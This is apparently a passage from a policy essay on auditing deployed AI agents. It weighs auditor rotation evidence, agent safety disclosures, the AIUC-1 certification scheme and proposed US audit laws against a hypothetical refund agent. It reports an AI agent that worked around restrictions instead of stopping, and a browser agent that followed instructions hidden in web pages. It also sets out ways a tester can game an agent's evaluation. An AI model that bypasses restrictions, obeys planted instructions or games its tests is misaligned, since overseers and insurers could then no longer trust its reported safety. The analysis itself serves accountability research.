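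| Years left | Rent at stake | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $2.54m | $1.27m | $0.5m | Conceal |
| Three | $1.99m | $0.99m | $0.5m | Conceal |
| Two | $1.39m | $0.69m | $0.5m | Conceal |
| One | $0.73m | $0.36m | $0.5m | Report |
| One, then a year of advisory work only | $1.22m | $0.61m | $0.5m | Conceal |

The rule changes the firm's decision only at the end of the term, and the next firm starts with a full term of profits to protect. The last row assumes that the outgoing firm hopes to sell the deployer one more year of advice, and that reporting the fault would cut its chance of getting that work by the same 50 points. This is enough to cancel the effect of rotation. Preventing that would require a rule that bars the outgoing firm from selling advice to the deployer for some years.

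A successor who reopens old files could lead the firm to report honestly earlier. With two years left, the firm would report the fault if it thought the chance of discovery was above 7% rather than 5%.

### Changing the partner

The accounting researchers Lennox, Wu and Zhang reported in 2014 that partner rotation improved audits in China. They examined the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts, and found that these were more common in a departing partner's final year and the new partner's first year. They argued that departing partners work harder in their final year to avoid the embarrassment of a successor finding their mistakes.

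In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) also found better audits in the three years after a compulsory change of partner in a sample of 273 listed Chinese companies. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Partner rotation did not help where legal institutions were stronger or a few large audit firms dominated.

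China lets audit partners return to a former client after two years. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, partners who returned tended to treat those clients more favourably. The United States requires a five-year break, which makes the prospect of returning less valuable.

The largest American study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found that partner rotation had almost no effect on audit quality. It used confidential PCAOB records on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, covering 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them at the mandatory five-year limit. The study followed each client through its partners' terms and compared unusual accruals, restatements, going-concern warnings, fraud risk scores and inspection findings.

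Nearly all of these measures were unrelated to how long the partner had served. The study could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets, so a large effect on accruals is unlikely. Companies did announce more corrections of old accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which suggests that some new partners found their predecessors' mistakes. But new errors were no rarer in those years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), which describes the final version of the study.

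In a new partner's first year, the audit took only 2.2% more hours than in the third, and the client paid 1.4% less. The discount appeared mainly in cities where audit firms competed strongly. Partners also worked less towards the end of their terms. From 2012 to 2014, lead partners spent about 15% fewer hours on a client in their fifth year than in their third. Gipper and colleagues think this was partly because successors to partners with large clients began learning the job before the handover. That preparation limits disruption, but a successor who learns about the client from the outgoing partner may also look at it less independently.

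A smaller American study suggests some harm. Whited and three colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes that companies attributed to the five-year limit. CPA Practice Advisor reports that the researchers found no improvement afterwards and some evidence of more serious errors in the first year or two. They urged caution because such errors are rare and the sample was small.

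The American and Chinese results may differ because American auditors already faced inspections and a high risk of lawsuits, and their five-year limit may have been short enough to prevent much harm from familiarity. Few assessors of AI agents face comparable penalties, so partner rotation might help them more than it helped American auditors. But the Chinese provinces where rotation helped most also had many competing firms.

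### Experiments on changing the firm

*An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001) compared four sets of rules in a laboratory. Managers could keep or replace their auditors freely, had to keep an auditor for a time, had to change auditors periodically, or faced both requirements. Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased towards managers under the two sets of rules that required a change. Without that requirement, many managers chose to keep the same auditor. Reports became more favourable to managers in these long relationships, but managers also invested more, so rotation may reduce investment even when it makes reports less biased.

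The experiment by Bowlin and colleagues gave a less consistent result. Participants worked in anonymous pairs over a computer network. The "manager" chose between aggressive and conservative reporting and could make claims about that choice. The "auditor" chose between a cheap check and an expensive one. The cheap check was the better choice if the manager had reported conservatively and the worse choice if the manager had reported aggressively.

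Rotation made auditors less trusting when they judged how likely the manager's claims were to be true, but more trusting when they judged how likely the claims were to be false. Bowlin and colleagues suggest that experience with one manager gives auditors more material for whichever possibility they are considering. They think asking auditors to look for falsehoods may therefore be a cheaper remedy than rotation.

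Dopuch and colleagues tested willingness to issue a biased report, whereas Bowlin and colleagues tested suspicion, so rotation could reduce deliberate favours and still make auditors worse at noticing deception. Rotation might help an assessor who confirms that the refund agent follows the retailer's policy, but one who looks for ways to cheat the agent might do better with long experience of it.

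### Italy's nine-year limit

Italy introduced mandatory rotation of audit firms in 1975, and by the mid-1980s the rule applied to all listed companies. A company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so the auditor had to leave after nine years. Most companies kept their auditor for the full nine. An auditor could hope for renewal in its first two terms but not in its third, which makes Italy a good place to test the decision rule.

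Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied 171 companies from 1985 to 2004, with 1,184 yearly observations. They looked at working capital, roughly the stock and unpaid customer bills a company holds minus what it owes its suppliers. Managers can inflate profit by overstating it. The researchers estimated the suspicious part as follows:

abnormal working capital = actual working capital − (last year's working capital ÷ last year's sales) × this year's sales

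If sales rise by 10% and working capital rises by 20%, the increase beyond 10% counts as abnormal. On average, abnormal working capital was lower in the third term than in the first by 1.2% of sales. Companies also recognised losses sooner in the third term, and share prices responded more strongly to their profit figures.

These results fit the economic theory, which predicts stricter audits as the profitable years run out. They count against the idea that long relationships steadily make auditors more lenient. But auditors also learn about a client over nine years, which could produce much of the same pattern. Cautious accounts are also not always more accurate.

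Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, a study written with Jere Francis, measured the costs:

- The outgoing firm charged 7% more than normal in its final year, without working less carefully.
- The incoming firm charged 16% less than normal in its first year, although it worked 17% more hours. Its income per hour was therefore about 28% below normal.
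- In later years the new firm charged more than normal, and the extra fees exceeded the initial discount.
- Reported profits were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later.

Both Italian studies found weaker results early in an auditor's time with a client, but drew different lessons. A fixed final term helps if new auditors do worse because they hope for renewal, but if the cause is that they don't yet know the client, each compulsory change brings the problem back. Corbella and colleagues, also studying Italy, found fewer signs of managed earnings after rotation once they took fees into account, so the evidence conflicts even within one country.

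American companies that changed audit firms by choice had similarly mixed results. Gipper and colleagues examined 431 such changes and estimated that fees in the new firm's first year were about 15% lower, and audit hours about 9% higher, than in the first year after an ordinary change of partner. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's internal controls, but PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firms' work. Some of these companies probably changed firms because something had gone wrong, so the figures may overstate the disruption from a planned rotation.

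### Two kinds of rotation at once

From 2006 Italy also required a new lead partner after six years. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of changing the partner from those of changing the firm. A change of partner was associated with a 26% to 36% reduction in measures of managed earnings. Changing the firm as well added no improvement. Investors responded more strongly to reported profits after a partner rotation and less strongly after a firm rotation. This difference disappeared when the study compared only the year of the change with the year before.

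One explanation is that changing the partner produces the benefit, and changing the firm cancels it because the old firm's knowledge is lost. Another, from Horton and colleagues, is that partners may be careful because they know a rival firm will eventually take over. If no rival was coming, the firm might prefer to leave a partner's mistake alone, since correcting it could embarrass the firm and annoy the client. Italy never had partner rotation alone, so the study cannot show which explanation is right. The absence of a benefit in the United States, where companies don't have to change audit firms, is consistent with the second.

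The EU's ten-year limit only began to force companies to change audit firms around 2020, so most European evidence comes from national rules. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* cites a 2020 study by De Jong and colleagues, which found that Dutch audits were weaker early in a firm's time with a client. Italy's nine-year limit is close to the EU's basic term, but many EU companies can keep a firm for 20 years if they hold a public tender. Any benefit that comes as a firm nears its compulsory departure would then arrive much later.

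### South Korea's experiments

Starting in 2006, South Korea required companies to change audit firms after two three-year terms. The rule applied to companies that had already kept an auditor for six years, so many had to change at once. Regulators proposed repealing the rule in 2008, and it ended after 2010.

Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, found no significant change in abnormal accruals among companies that had to rotate. These companies paid higher audit fees than before the rule, but lower fees than companies that kept their auditors while it was in force. Audit fees and hours also rose among companies that did not have to change firms. This suggests that the rule affected the whole market, but the study does not separate its effect from those of other changes after 2006. Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory Audit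 Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, likewise concluded that the policy had not worked as intended, and found that audits were better where audit firms had served longer.

South Korea had separately required companies to keep an auditor for at least three years, which in theory protects auditors from dismissal. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* estimated whether each company would have kept or replaced its auditor given a free choice. Companies that had to keep an auditor they would have kept anyway received more favourable opinions and had more accounting irregularities. They were also more likely to reappoint the auditor when the compulsory period ended. The study found no such advantage for companies that had to change auditors and would have done so anyway. Other research found that the minimum term improved audits on average, so a guaranteed term may protect most auditors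 while a few still favour their clients in the hope of reappointment.

Mandatory rotation rules let companies pick the next auditor. South Korea's regulator could also impose an auditor on companies it considered likely to manipulate their accounts. Kim and Yi found in 2009 that earnings management fell afterwards, but Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta report that they warned against applying this result to ordinary rotation. A company may behave better because it knows the regulator suspects it, whoever the auditor is.

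A later scheme extended assignment to ordinary listed companies, starting with their 2020 accounts. After a company has chosen its own auditor for six years, the regulator picks one for the next three. Assignment prevents the company from replacing one lenient firm with another. Factories in Gujarat could still do this under the three-year limit, which failed to prevent false pollution reports. But an assigned auditor may still hope the company will hire it for other work, or choose it as auditor when the assignment ends.

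### How long a term should be for AI agents

If a deployer changed its agent every month, one lead assessor would see 60 versions in five years, and one firm would see 120 in ten. A rotation limit based on the number of certificates issued, or triggered by a major redesign, would therefore suit agents better than one based only on years.

Very short terms also have a drawback. In Italy, accounts were less reliable in the first three years after a change of auditor, and an assessor of AI agents who was replaced after a year might never get past a similar stage. Some of what the assessor learned would lose value when the deployer replaced the underlying model. Knowledge of the refund policy, the order database and common frauds would last longer, and the outgoing assessor could pass on much of it by handing over test conversations and fault reports.

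### A market with three assessors

Suppose only three firms are qualified to assess the refund agent. One built the agent's safeguards, so it cannot judge them, and another has reached the end of its term. That leaves one firm, which can charge the retailer a high price. This firm also has less reason to fear dismissal, which helps its independence, but the retailer cannot replace it even if its testing is poor.

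The next rotation could be worse. If the outgoing firm has redesigned the safeguards in the meantime, it can't return, and no qualified assessor will remain when the third firm's term ends. If it stays out of consulting and returns, the same two firms will alternate. Each would know that the other will soon examine its files, and both could gain by reviewing each other's work leniently.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite a model by Gietzmann and Sen in which rotating audit firms is worth the cost only where a few clients are very important to the auditor. A new AI assessor with only three deployers as clients would depend heavily on each of them. But a market with so few clients per assessor may also have very few assessors, which could make rotation hardest to carry out where it would most improve independence.

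### New lead, new firm or repeated tests

A deployer could change the lead assessor, change the firm, or pay a second assessor to repeat some of the tests. In the earlier example of the European fee cap, the assessment fee was $1.2m a year, made up of $1m in costs and $0.2m in profit for the firm. If AI assessors needed the same extra hours as auditors, a new lead assessor would add about $22,000 in the first year, based on the American figure of 2.2%. A new firm would add about $170,000, based on the Italian figure of 17%. Repeating a random 10% of the tests would cost about $100,000 every year if costs rose in proportion to the number of tests.

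Repeated tests also change the firm's calculation from the start. If only one test reveals the fault, and the second assessor has a 10% chance of repeating that test, the chance that someone discovers the concealed fault rises from 5% to 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%. Discovery still costs $10m, so the firm expects to lose $1.45m by concealing the fault, more than the $1.27m it expects to lose by reporting it with four years left.

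| Measure | Extra cost per year, with four-year terms | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| New lead assessor | $5,500 | The firm has as much to lose as before, and still conceals |
| New firm | $42,500 | Reports with one year left, unless it expects advisory work afterwards |
| Second assessor repeats 10% of tests | $100,000 | Reports throughout the term |

Changing the lead assessor is worth the small burden wherever the firm has at least two people able to do the job. It would help most if the main danger were that assessors become too familiar with the client or are reluctant to overturn their own decisions. It doesn't require a competitive market, but a specialist firm with only one expert could not comply. A new lead whose bonus depends on the same client would also face the same financial pressure as the previous one.

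Rotation makes sense where several qualified assessors have no other ties to the deployer and can learn its systems quickly, and where the outgoing firm cannot sell the deployer advice soon afterwards. These conditions would rarely hold with only three assessors in the market. Rotation would work better if an insurer or regulator chose the new firm. A new firm may design different tests and so find weaknesses that repeating the old tests would miss. For example, the consultancy tested the refund agent with large claims, and repeating those tests would never reveal the agent's weakness against many small claims.

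Repeated testing suits a market with few assessors because the second tester does not need to be able to run a whole assessment. A university or government laboratory could repeat the tests, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat. The tests have to be repeatable, someone other than the first assessor has to choose the sample, and a false report has to carry a substantial penalty. In the example, if discovery cost the firm only $2m, a 14.5% chance of discovery would mean an expected cost of $0.29m, and the firm would again conceal the fault.

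## How deployed AI agents are assessed today

For most widely used AI agents, information about what assessors tested isn't public, and outsiders need it to repeat the tests. Companies do most of the testing themselves and decide how much access outsiders get. One certification scheme for agents keeps the final audit separate from consulting, but the company that runs the scheme also helps clients pass, carries out the technical tests and earns money from insuring the agents.

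### What companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* records what the companies behind 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. It found documented outside tests only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The companies had published scores on tests of ability for nine agents, often without any safety results.

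Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's report on tests and known risks) that covered the agent rather than the model inside it. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index, 13 of the agents work with very little human involvement, and only the four with such system cards disclose any safety tests of the agent itself.

These figures count only what has been published, and a company may have tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private. The researchers ran no tests of their own, and when they sent each company its entry to correct, only four gave substantive replies.

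The refund agent is most like those that companies build from ready-made parts on the 13 business platforms in the Index. Two-thirds of the safety information the researchers looked for was missing for these platforms, compared with 44% for chat assistants. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives no methods or results. The platform's provider can't foresee what every customer will build, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. A retailer that used such a platform would have to find out for itself whether its £100 limit stopped fraud.

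### Who tests, and with what access

At the leading AI developers, internal teams first measure what a model can do and then judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes its members' practice in *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which treats outside assessment as an addition to that process "where appropriate". The developer usually decides when that is. One developer commits in its safety framework to outside tests of its safeguards only if it thinks a product warrants them and good testers are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 25% for third-party replication because it contains no explicit commitment to have any test repeated.

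According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators can only send a system inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. A few, mainly government institutes, have also seen internal documents or the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers grant deeper access under confidential contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some published reports leave out the methods, or even the evaluator's name. Most assessments also cover a system at only one point in time, and developers often update it without inviting the evaluator back.

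Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels to show how far an assessment is from a mature audit. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They say that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did one of the first audits to reach this level when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. The second level requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level.

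Some developers do more than others to arrange outside assessment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. Both findings concern companies that train models, so they don't show that a retailer using one of those models has had its own agent tested.

Evaluators get their funding from several sources. METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It therefore has no assessment fee to lose, but a developer could still withdraw access. METR commits to disclosing any conflict of interest it can't remove. Brundage and colleagues note that some other evaluators also depend on AI companies for funding.

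### Audits of whole systems

The refund agent's weakness is in how its parts work together. The model may follow its instructions perfectly while the £100 limit lets through many small false claims. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that could catch such failures. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits of how an AI system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings.

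Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Over half did not explicitly name an auditor role, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Most of the people involved were neither external nor independent, so that, as Davis and colleagues put it, "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". Access seems to be one reason for relying on insiders, since developers and managers can open data and code that outsiders can't. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

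Some of the audits also covered less than their stated scope. One study was meant to audit systems that identify skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them. The retailer would be doing the same if it certified its refund agent because the agent's model classifies claims correctly, without checking how often one customer can claim.

Davis and colleagues reviewed mostly academic writing and ran their searches in November 2024, before companies released many of today's agents. Their percentages describe research on system audits, so the share of deployers that now use an independent auditor could be higher or lower.

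### How AIUC-1 works

A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers a certificate for individual agents, AIUC-1. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 requirements, covering risks such as data leaks, false answers and unauthorised actions.

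Schellman, an audit firm that was the first to win accreditation for the scheme, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). It usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and lists the gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to close them, including by changing policies and technical safeguards.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic threats, such as hidden instructions meant to make it leak data or misuse its tools.
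4. An accredited audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter. The company that built the agent pays an annual fee, so a retailer that built its own agent would pay the fee itself. AIUC's founders put the fee at five or six figures in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC.

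| Role | Who fills it | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from large companies, researchers and some of the firms it certifies | More clients if the standard becomes popular |
| Accrediting auditors | AIUC | More firms able to audit for the scheme |
| Closing gaps, technical testing and issuing the certificate | AIUC | The client's annual fee |
| Final audit | An accredited firm that the client chooses | An audit fee and the hope of repeat business |
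| Insurance | AIUC designs and prices the policy, and a partner insurer pays claims | Premiums for the insurer and commission for AIUC |

The scheme does separate some of these roles. According to a vendor's listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, an audit firm may not also help a client prepare. The listing showed one accredited auditor in February 2026. An announcement by Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, names five others, including BDO and Grant Thornton. Clients have some choice, which reduces the risk of a monopoly but also lets them look for a lenient auditor. Schellman considers itself free of conflicts because it doesn't sell these clients advice, but like any auditor chosen by its clients, it can still lose the next contract.

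AIUC faces a self-review threat because it tests safeguards it has just helped to repair. The founders told The Cognitive Revolution that large clients needed little help, but that they worked closely with their smallest client, which had two or three employees, to put the required safeguards in place. This probably made the client's product safer, but if AIUC had overlooked a kind of attack while designing the repairs, it could easily have overlooked it again in the tests.

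Certifiers of AI management systems (the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI) work under a stricter rule. The Indian accreditation board's version, NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), forbids them to do internal audits, under any name, for a client they certify. They may point out room for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. The rule doesn't apply to AIUC-1, which is a certification for agents.

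### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser also points out that the AIUC-1 standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides which system to certify and with which tools.

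AIUC's founders reply that the rating agencies had no direct financial stake in the accuracy of their ratings. Under AIUC's plan, the company would earn less, or nothing, from insurance if certified agents caused large losses. Cofounder Rune Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that heavy losses would also drive away AIUC's partner insurers and put it out of business.

The strength of this incentive depends on how much of any loss AIUC bears. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, notes that the partner insurer pays the claims while AIUC's commission varies with the results. A hypothetical certifier charges a client $100,000 a year and finds a serious fault. If it refuses the certificate, it has a 50% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $50,000 in fees over the next year. If it grants the certificate, there is a 5% chance of a $2m insurance claim.

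| What the certifier would lose after a claim | Expected cost of certifying | Expected cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole $2m | $100,000 | $50,000 | Refuse |
| Commission equal to 10% of the claim | $10,000 | $50,000 | Certify |
| The same commission, plus $1m of future insurance business | $60,000 | $50,000 | Refuse |

Kvist's argument corresponds to the last row, so it could hold even if the commission at stake is small. It would be weaker if the partner insurer tolerated occasional large claims. It also requires that clients buy the insurance and that faults cause losses someone can trace to the agent and claim for. For example, a retailer will not file a claim for thirty fraudulent refunds it never notices.

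Mindgard found no published procedure in the scheme for an agent that fails a quarterly test. If the refund agent failed, its insurer would need to know whether the certificate lapsed at once or whether the retailer could still display it while fixing the agent.

### Rules for outside evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the conditions cover access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal for conflicts of interest.

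These conditions suggest that the refund agent's insurer should ask the assessor to disclose what it could see and test, whether any of its pay depended on the verdict, and whether anyone with a tie to the retailer or the safeguards took part in the assessment. The last disclosure would have revealed the consultancy's role in setting the £100 limit.

Outsiders can't easily check such answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to examine evaluation projects, but had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were confidential. It also notes that the standard fits some projects poorly because it was written for outside evaluations of developers' systems. A deployer's test of its own agent is even further from that purpose.

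Governments are working to improve the tests themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, expects agreed practices to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

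### Five ways to flatter an agent

A company that tests its own agent makes many choices that readers of the result never see. If the retailer wants to announce that its refund agent wrongly pays no more than 1% of claims, it could use those choices to reach that figure without making up any data.

An agent's measured error rate depends on which tasks the test includes. Suppose a retailer tests its agent on 270 ordinary claims and 30 attempts at fraud. The agent wrongly pays 1% of the ordinary claims and 40% of the fraudulent ones, for an overall error rate of 4.9%. If the retailer decides that fraud belongs in a separate security review and drops those 30 cases, the rate falls to 1%.

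A retailer can raise its agent's chance of passing by repeating the test. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 2%, and it passes if it makes no more than two errors in 200 randomly chosen claims. It has a 24% chance of passing on a single try. If the retailer draws a new sample up to five times and reports only a pass, the chance rises to 74%.

Test results also depend on how many times each case is tried. Suppose the refund agent rejects a false claim 96% of the time on a single try. If attempts are independent, a fraudster who submits ten rewordings of the claim has a 34% chance of being paid. A retailer that tests each false claim only once can report the 96% without measuring this larger risk.

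Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so a company may have a language model grade them. Language models tend to favour their own output when grading, and since nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the grader could easily come from the same family as the agent. But a grader has less room for favouritism when the company has recorded the correct refund in advance.

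Suppose the agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 conversations and the grader misses 20 of them. The reported error rate is then 3% instead of 5%. If people regraded a random sample of 300 conversations that the grader had passed, they would find about six of the missed errors and could correct the estimate. The retailer would need to publish that check along with the score.

A retailer that sets the pass mark after seeing the result can pass any agent. A vague standard has much the same effect, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones. A numerical threshold can also mislead if the sample is small. Two errors in 200 claims is a 1% error rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 3.6%.

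The retailer can choose when to test the agent, such as in a quiet month or just before it changes the model. If it changes the agent monthly but tests it quarterly, two of every three versions go untested. Zeltser advises customers to ask for the latest quarterly results and check which model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

A retailer can make these choices without intending to mislead anyone. An engineer who believes the agent is safe may sincerely regard a failed run as a fluke and a successful one as representative, as the moral seduction theory would predict. Fixing all five choices in writing before the test would limit both deliberate and unconscious bias in the agent's favor, but only if someone else held the document and received the result of every run. An outside assessor can favor an agent in the same ways, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their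 own measures instead of confirming ones the company has selected.

### Faults that outsiders find

A company that runs an agent also decides what counts as an incident and when to report it, unless a law or contract decides for it. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

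One of the eight is Comet, a web browser from the company Perplexity whose built-in agent carries out tasks without stopping for approval. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet could follow instructions hidden in a web page, and that attackers could use web addresses to extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity had published research on defending against hidden instructions, but the Index found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no information about third-party testing.

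Known incidents are a poor guide to which agents are safest. Anthropic's Claude Code is also among the eight agents with known incidents, although it was the only agent for which the researchers found information on every safety topic they covered. An agent that nobody examines may have no recorded incidents. Researchers can investigate a browser that anyone can use, but they cannot see the refund agent's private logs. If the agent paid thirty fraudulent claims, its insurer would not know until the retailer noticed the pattern and reported it.

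### The missing comparison

The obvious way to measure self-review bias is to compare a company's own results with an outsider's on the same agent, but the public record offers little to compare. At the end of 2025, only five of the 30 agents in the Index had any published internal safety results and only three had documented outside tests, so at most three had both. Even those results would be comparable only if both assessors had tested the same version on similar tasks.

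OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues consider promising. But a competitor may want to find faults in a rival's product, or may treat the rival gently because the rival is testing its own. If the two companies' findings differ, the difference could also come from using different tests. The size of self-review bias in the assessment of AI agents therefore remains unmeasured.

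An experiment could measure it by separating the effect of having made a decision from the effect of knowing the system. Comparing builders with outsiders would mix the two, because builders have choices to defend but also know where to look. A third group could know the system without having shaped it:

1. Fifty teams each build the safeguards for a different customer-service agent. An observer attends every meeting and reads every document but makes no decisions.
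2. The researchers freeze a copy of each agent, including its model, instructions, tools and policies.
3. One of the builders, the observer and an outsider assess the copy separately. They have similar skills, the same number of hours and the same flat fee, and the outsider receives the design documents.
4. The researchers record every test. Each assessor submits a report for a hypothetical insurer and a confidential list of faults, with a bonus for accuracy on the confidential list.
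5. A separate team with far more time searches for serious faults. The researchers add any confirmed faults that the three assessors found, and use the combined list as the standard.

Comparing observers with builders would measure self-review bias, and comparing observers with outsiders would measure the value of knowing the system. Suppose each agent has ten serious faults, and that on average observers report six, builders five and outsiders four and a half. Self-review would then reduce the number of faults reported by one, and knowledge of the system would increase it by one and a half. Builders would still be more useful than outsiders, but less useful than people who knew the system and had not designed it.

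The records and private lists would help explain the bias. A builder who never tested the agent with thirty small claims has a blind spot. A builder who ran that test, saw the agent pay and judged the problem minor even on the private list may be sincerely biased. A builder who put the fault on the private list but left it out of the report concealed it.

Fifty agents would probably be enough to detect a fairly large effect. If the difference between the shares of faults reported by builder and observer varied across agents with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of ten points. To test whether money makes self-review worse, the researchers could promise half the teams future work from the deployer if the agent passes. Detecting a ten-point difference between the teams promised work and the other teams would take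 about 200 agents.

The participants would know that someone was checking them, as Boeing did when it and the FAA certified aircraft in alternate weeks, so the study might understate the bias in ordinary work. An insurer could then run a field test by randomly sampling the certificates it receives, from firms that built the safeguards and firms that didn't, and paying for an unannounced reassessment of each. The two groups might still differ in other ways, but neither would know in advance which certificates the insurer would check.

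## Who should be allowed to assess AI agents

The newest American audit rules cover the largest AI developers, not companies that deploy agents. They bar auditors from having financial ties to the developer or charging fees that depend on the verdict, but they don't clearly stop auditors from selling the developer advice. A better rule for deployed agents would let anyone competent test them but bar anyone from certifying their own design. Where a failure could seriously harm outsiders, someone other than the deployer should choose the assessor.

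### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year on these terms:

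- The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including by employing or hiring experts in the safety of such models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.
- The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, though the developer can make it work on site and restrict copying and note-taking.
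- The report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The audit terms set no limit on advisory work and don't require auditor rotation. The act also leaves "financial interest" undefined. The term can't include the audit fee, which the act allows, but it is unclear whether it includes a consulting contract. An auditor could therefore argue that the act allows it to help a developer write its safety framework one year and audit the developer's compliance with that framework the next.

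The audit asks whether the developer followed the act and its own framework. A developer that wrote itself an undemanding framework could pass.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further. Six members from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it still in two House committees in September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

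The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two levels of assessment. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit, on almost the same terms as in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer followed its own rules. The process would run as follows:

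1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will carry out the recommended fixes.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's plans are good enough.
4. The developer sends the government that opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report.

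Sending the report to the developer and the regulator at the same time makes it harder for the developer to hide a bad result from the regulator, as happened at Boeing. But the bill does not stop a developer from pressing for changes to a draft.

The third step creates a self-review threat, because the IVO judges fixes it recommended. The bill's licensing rules could make this worse. If a model an IVO verified turns out to be unsafe, the IVO keeps its licence only if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This rewards an IVO for reporting faults early. But if the developer made the fixes and they didn't work, the IVO would risk its licence by admitting that they had failed.

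Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO. It is immune unless a victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Because this immunity lowers the legal risk of concealment, the threat of losing the IVO's licence would have to be the main deterrent.

The government could strengthen that threat by ordering extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill sets no minimum number of these rechecks.

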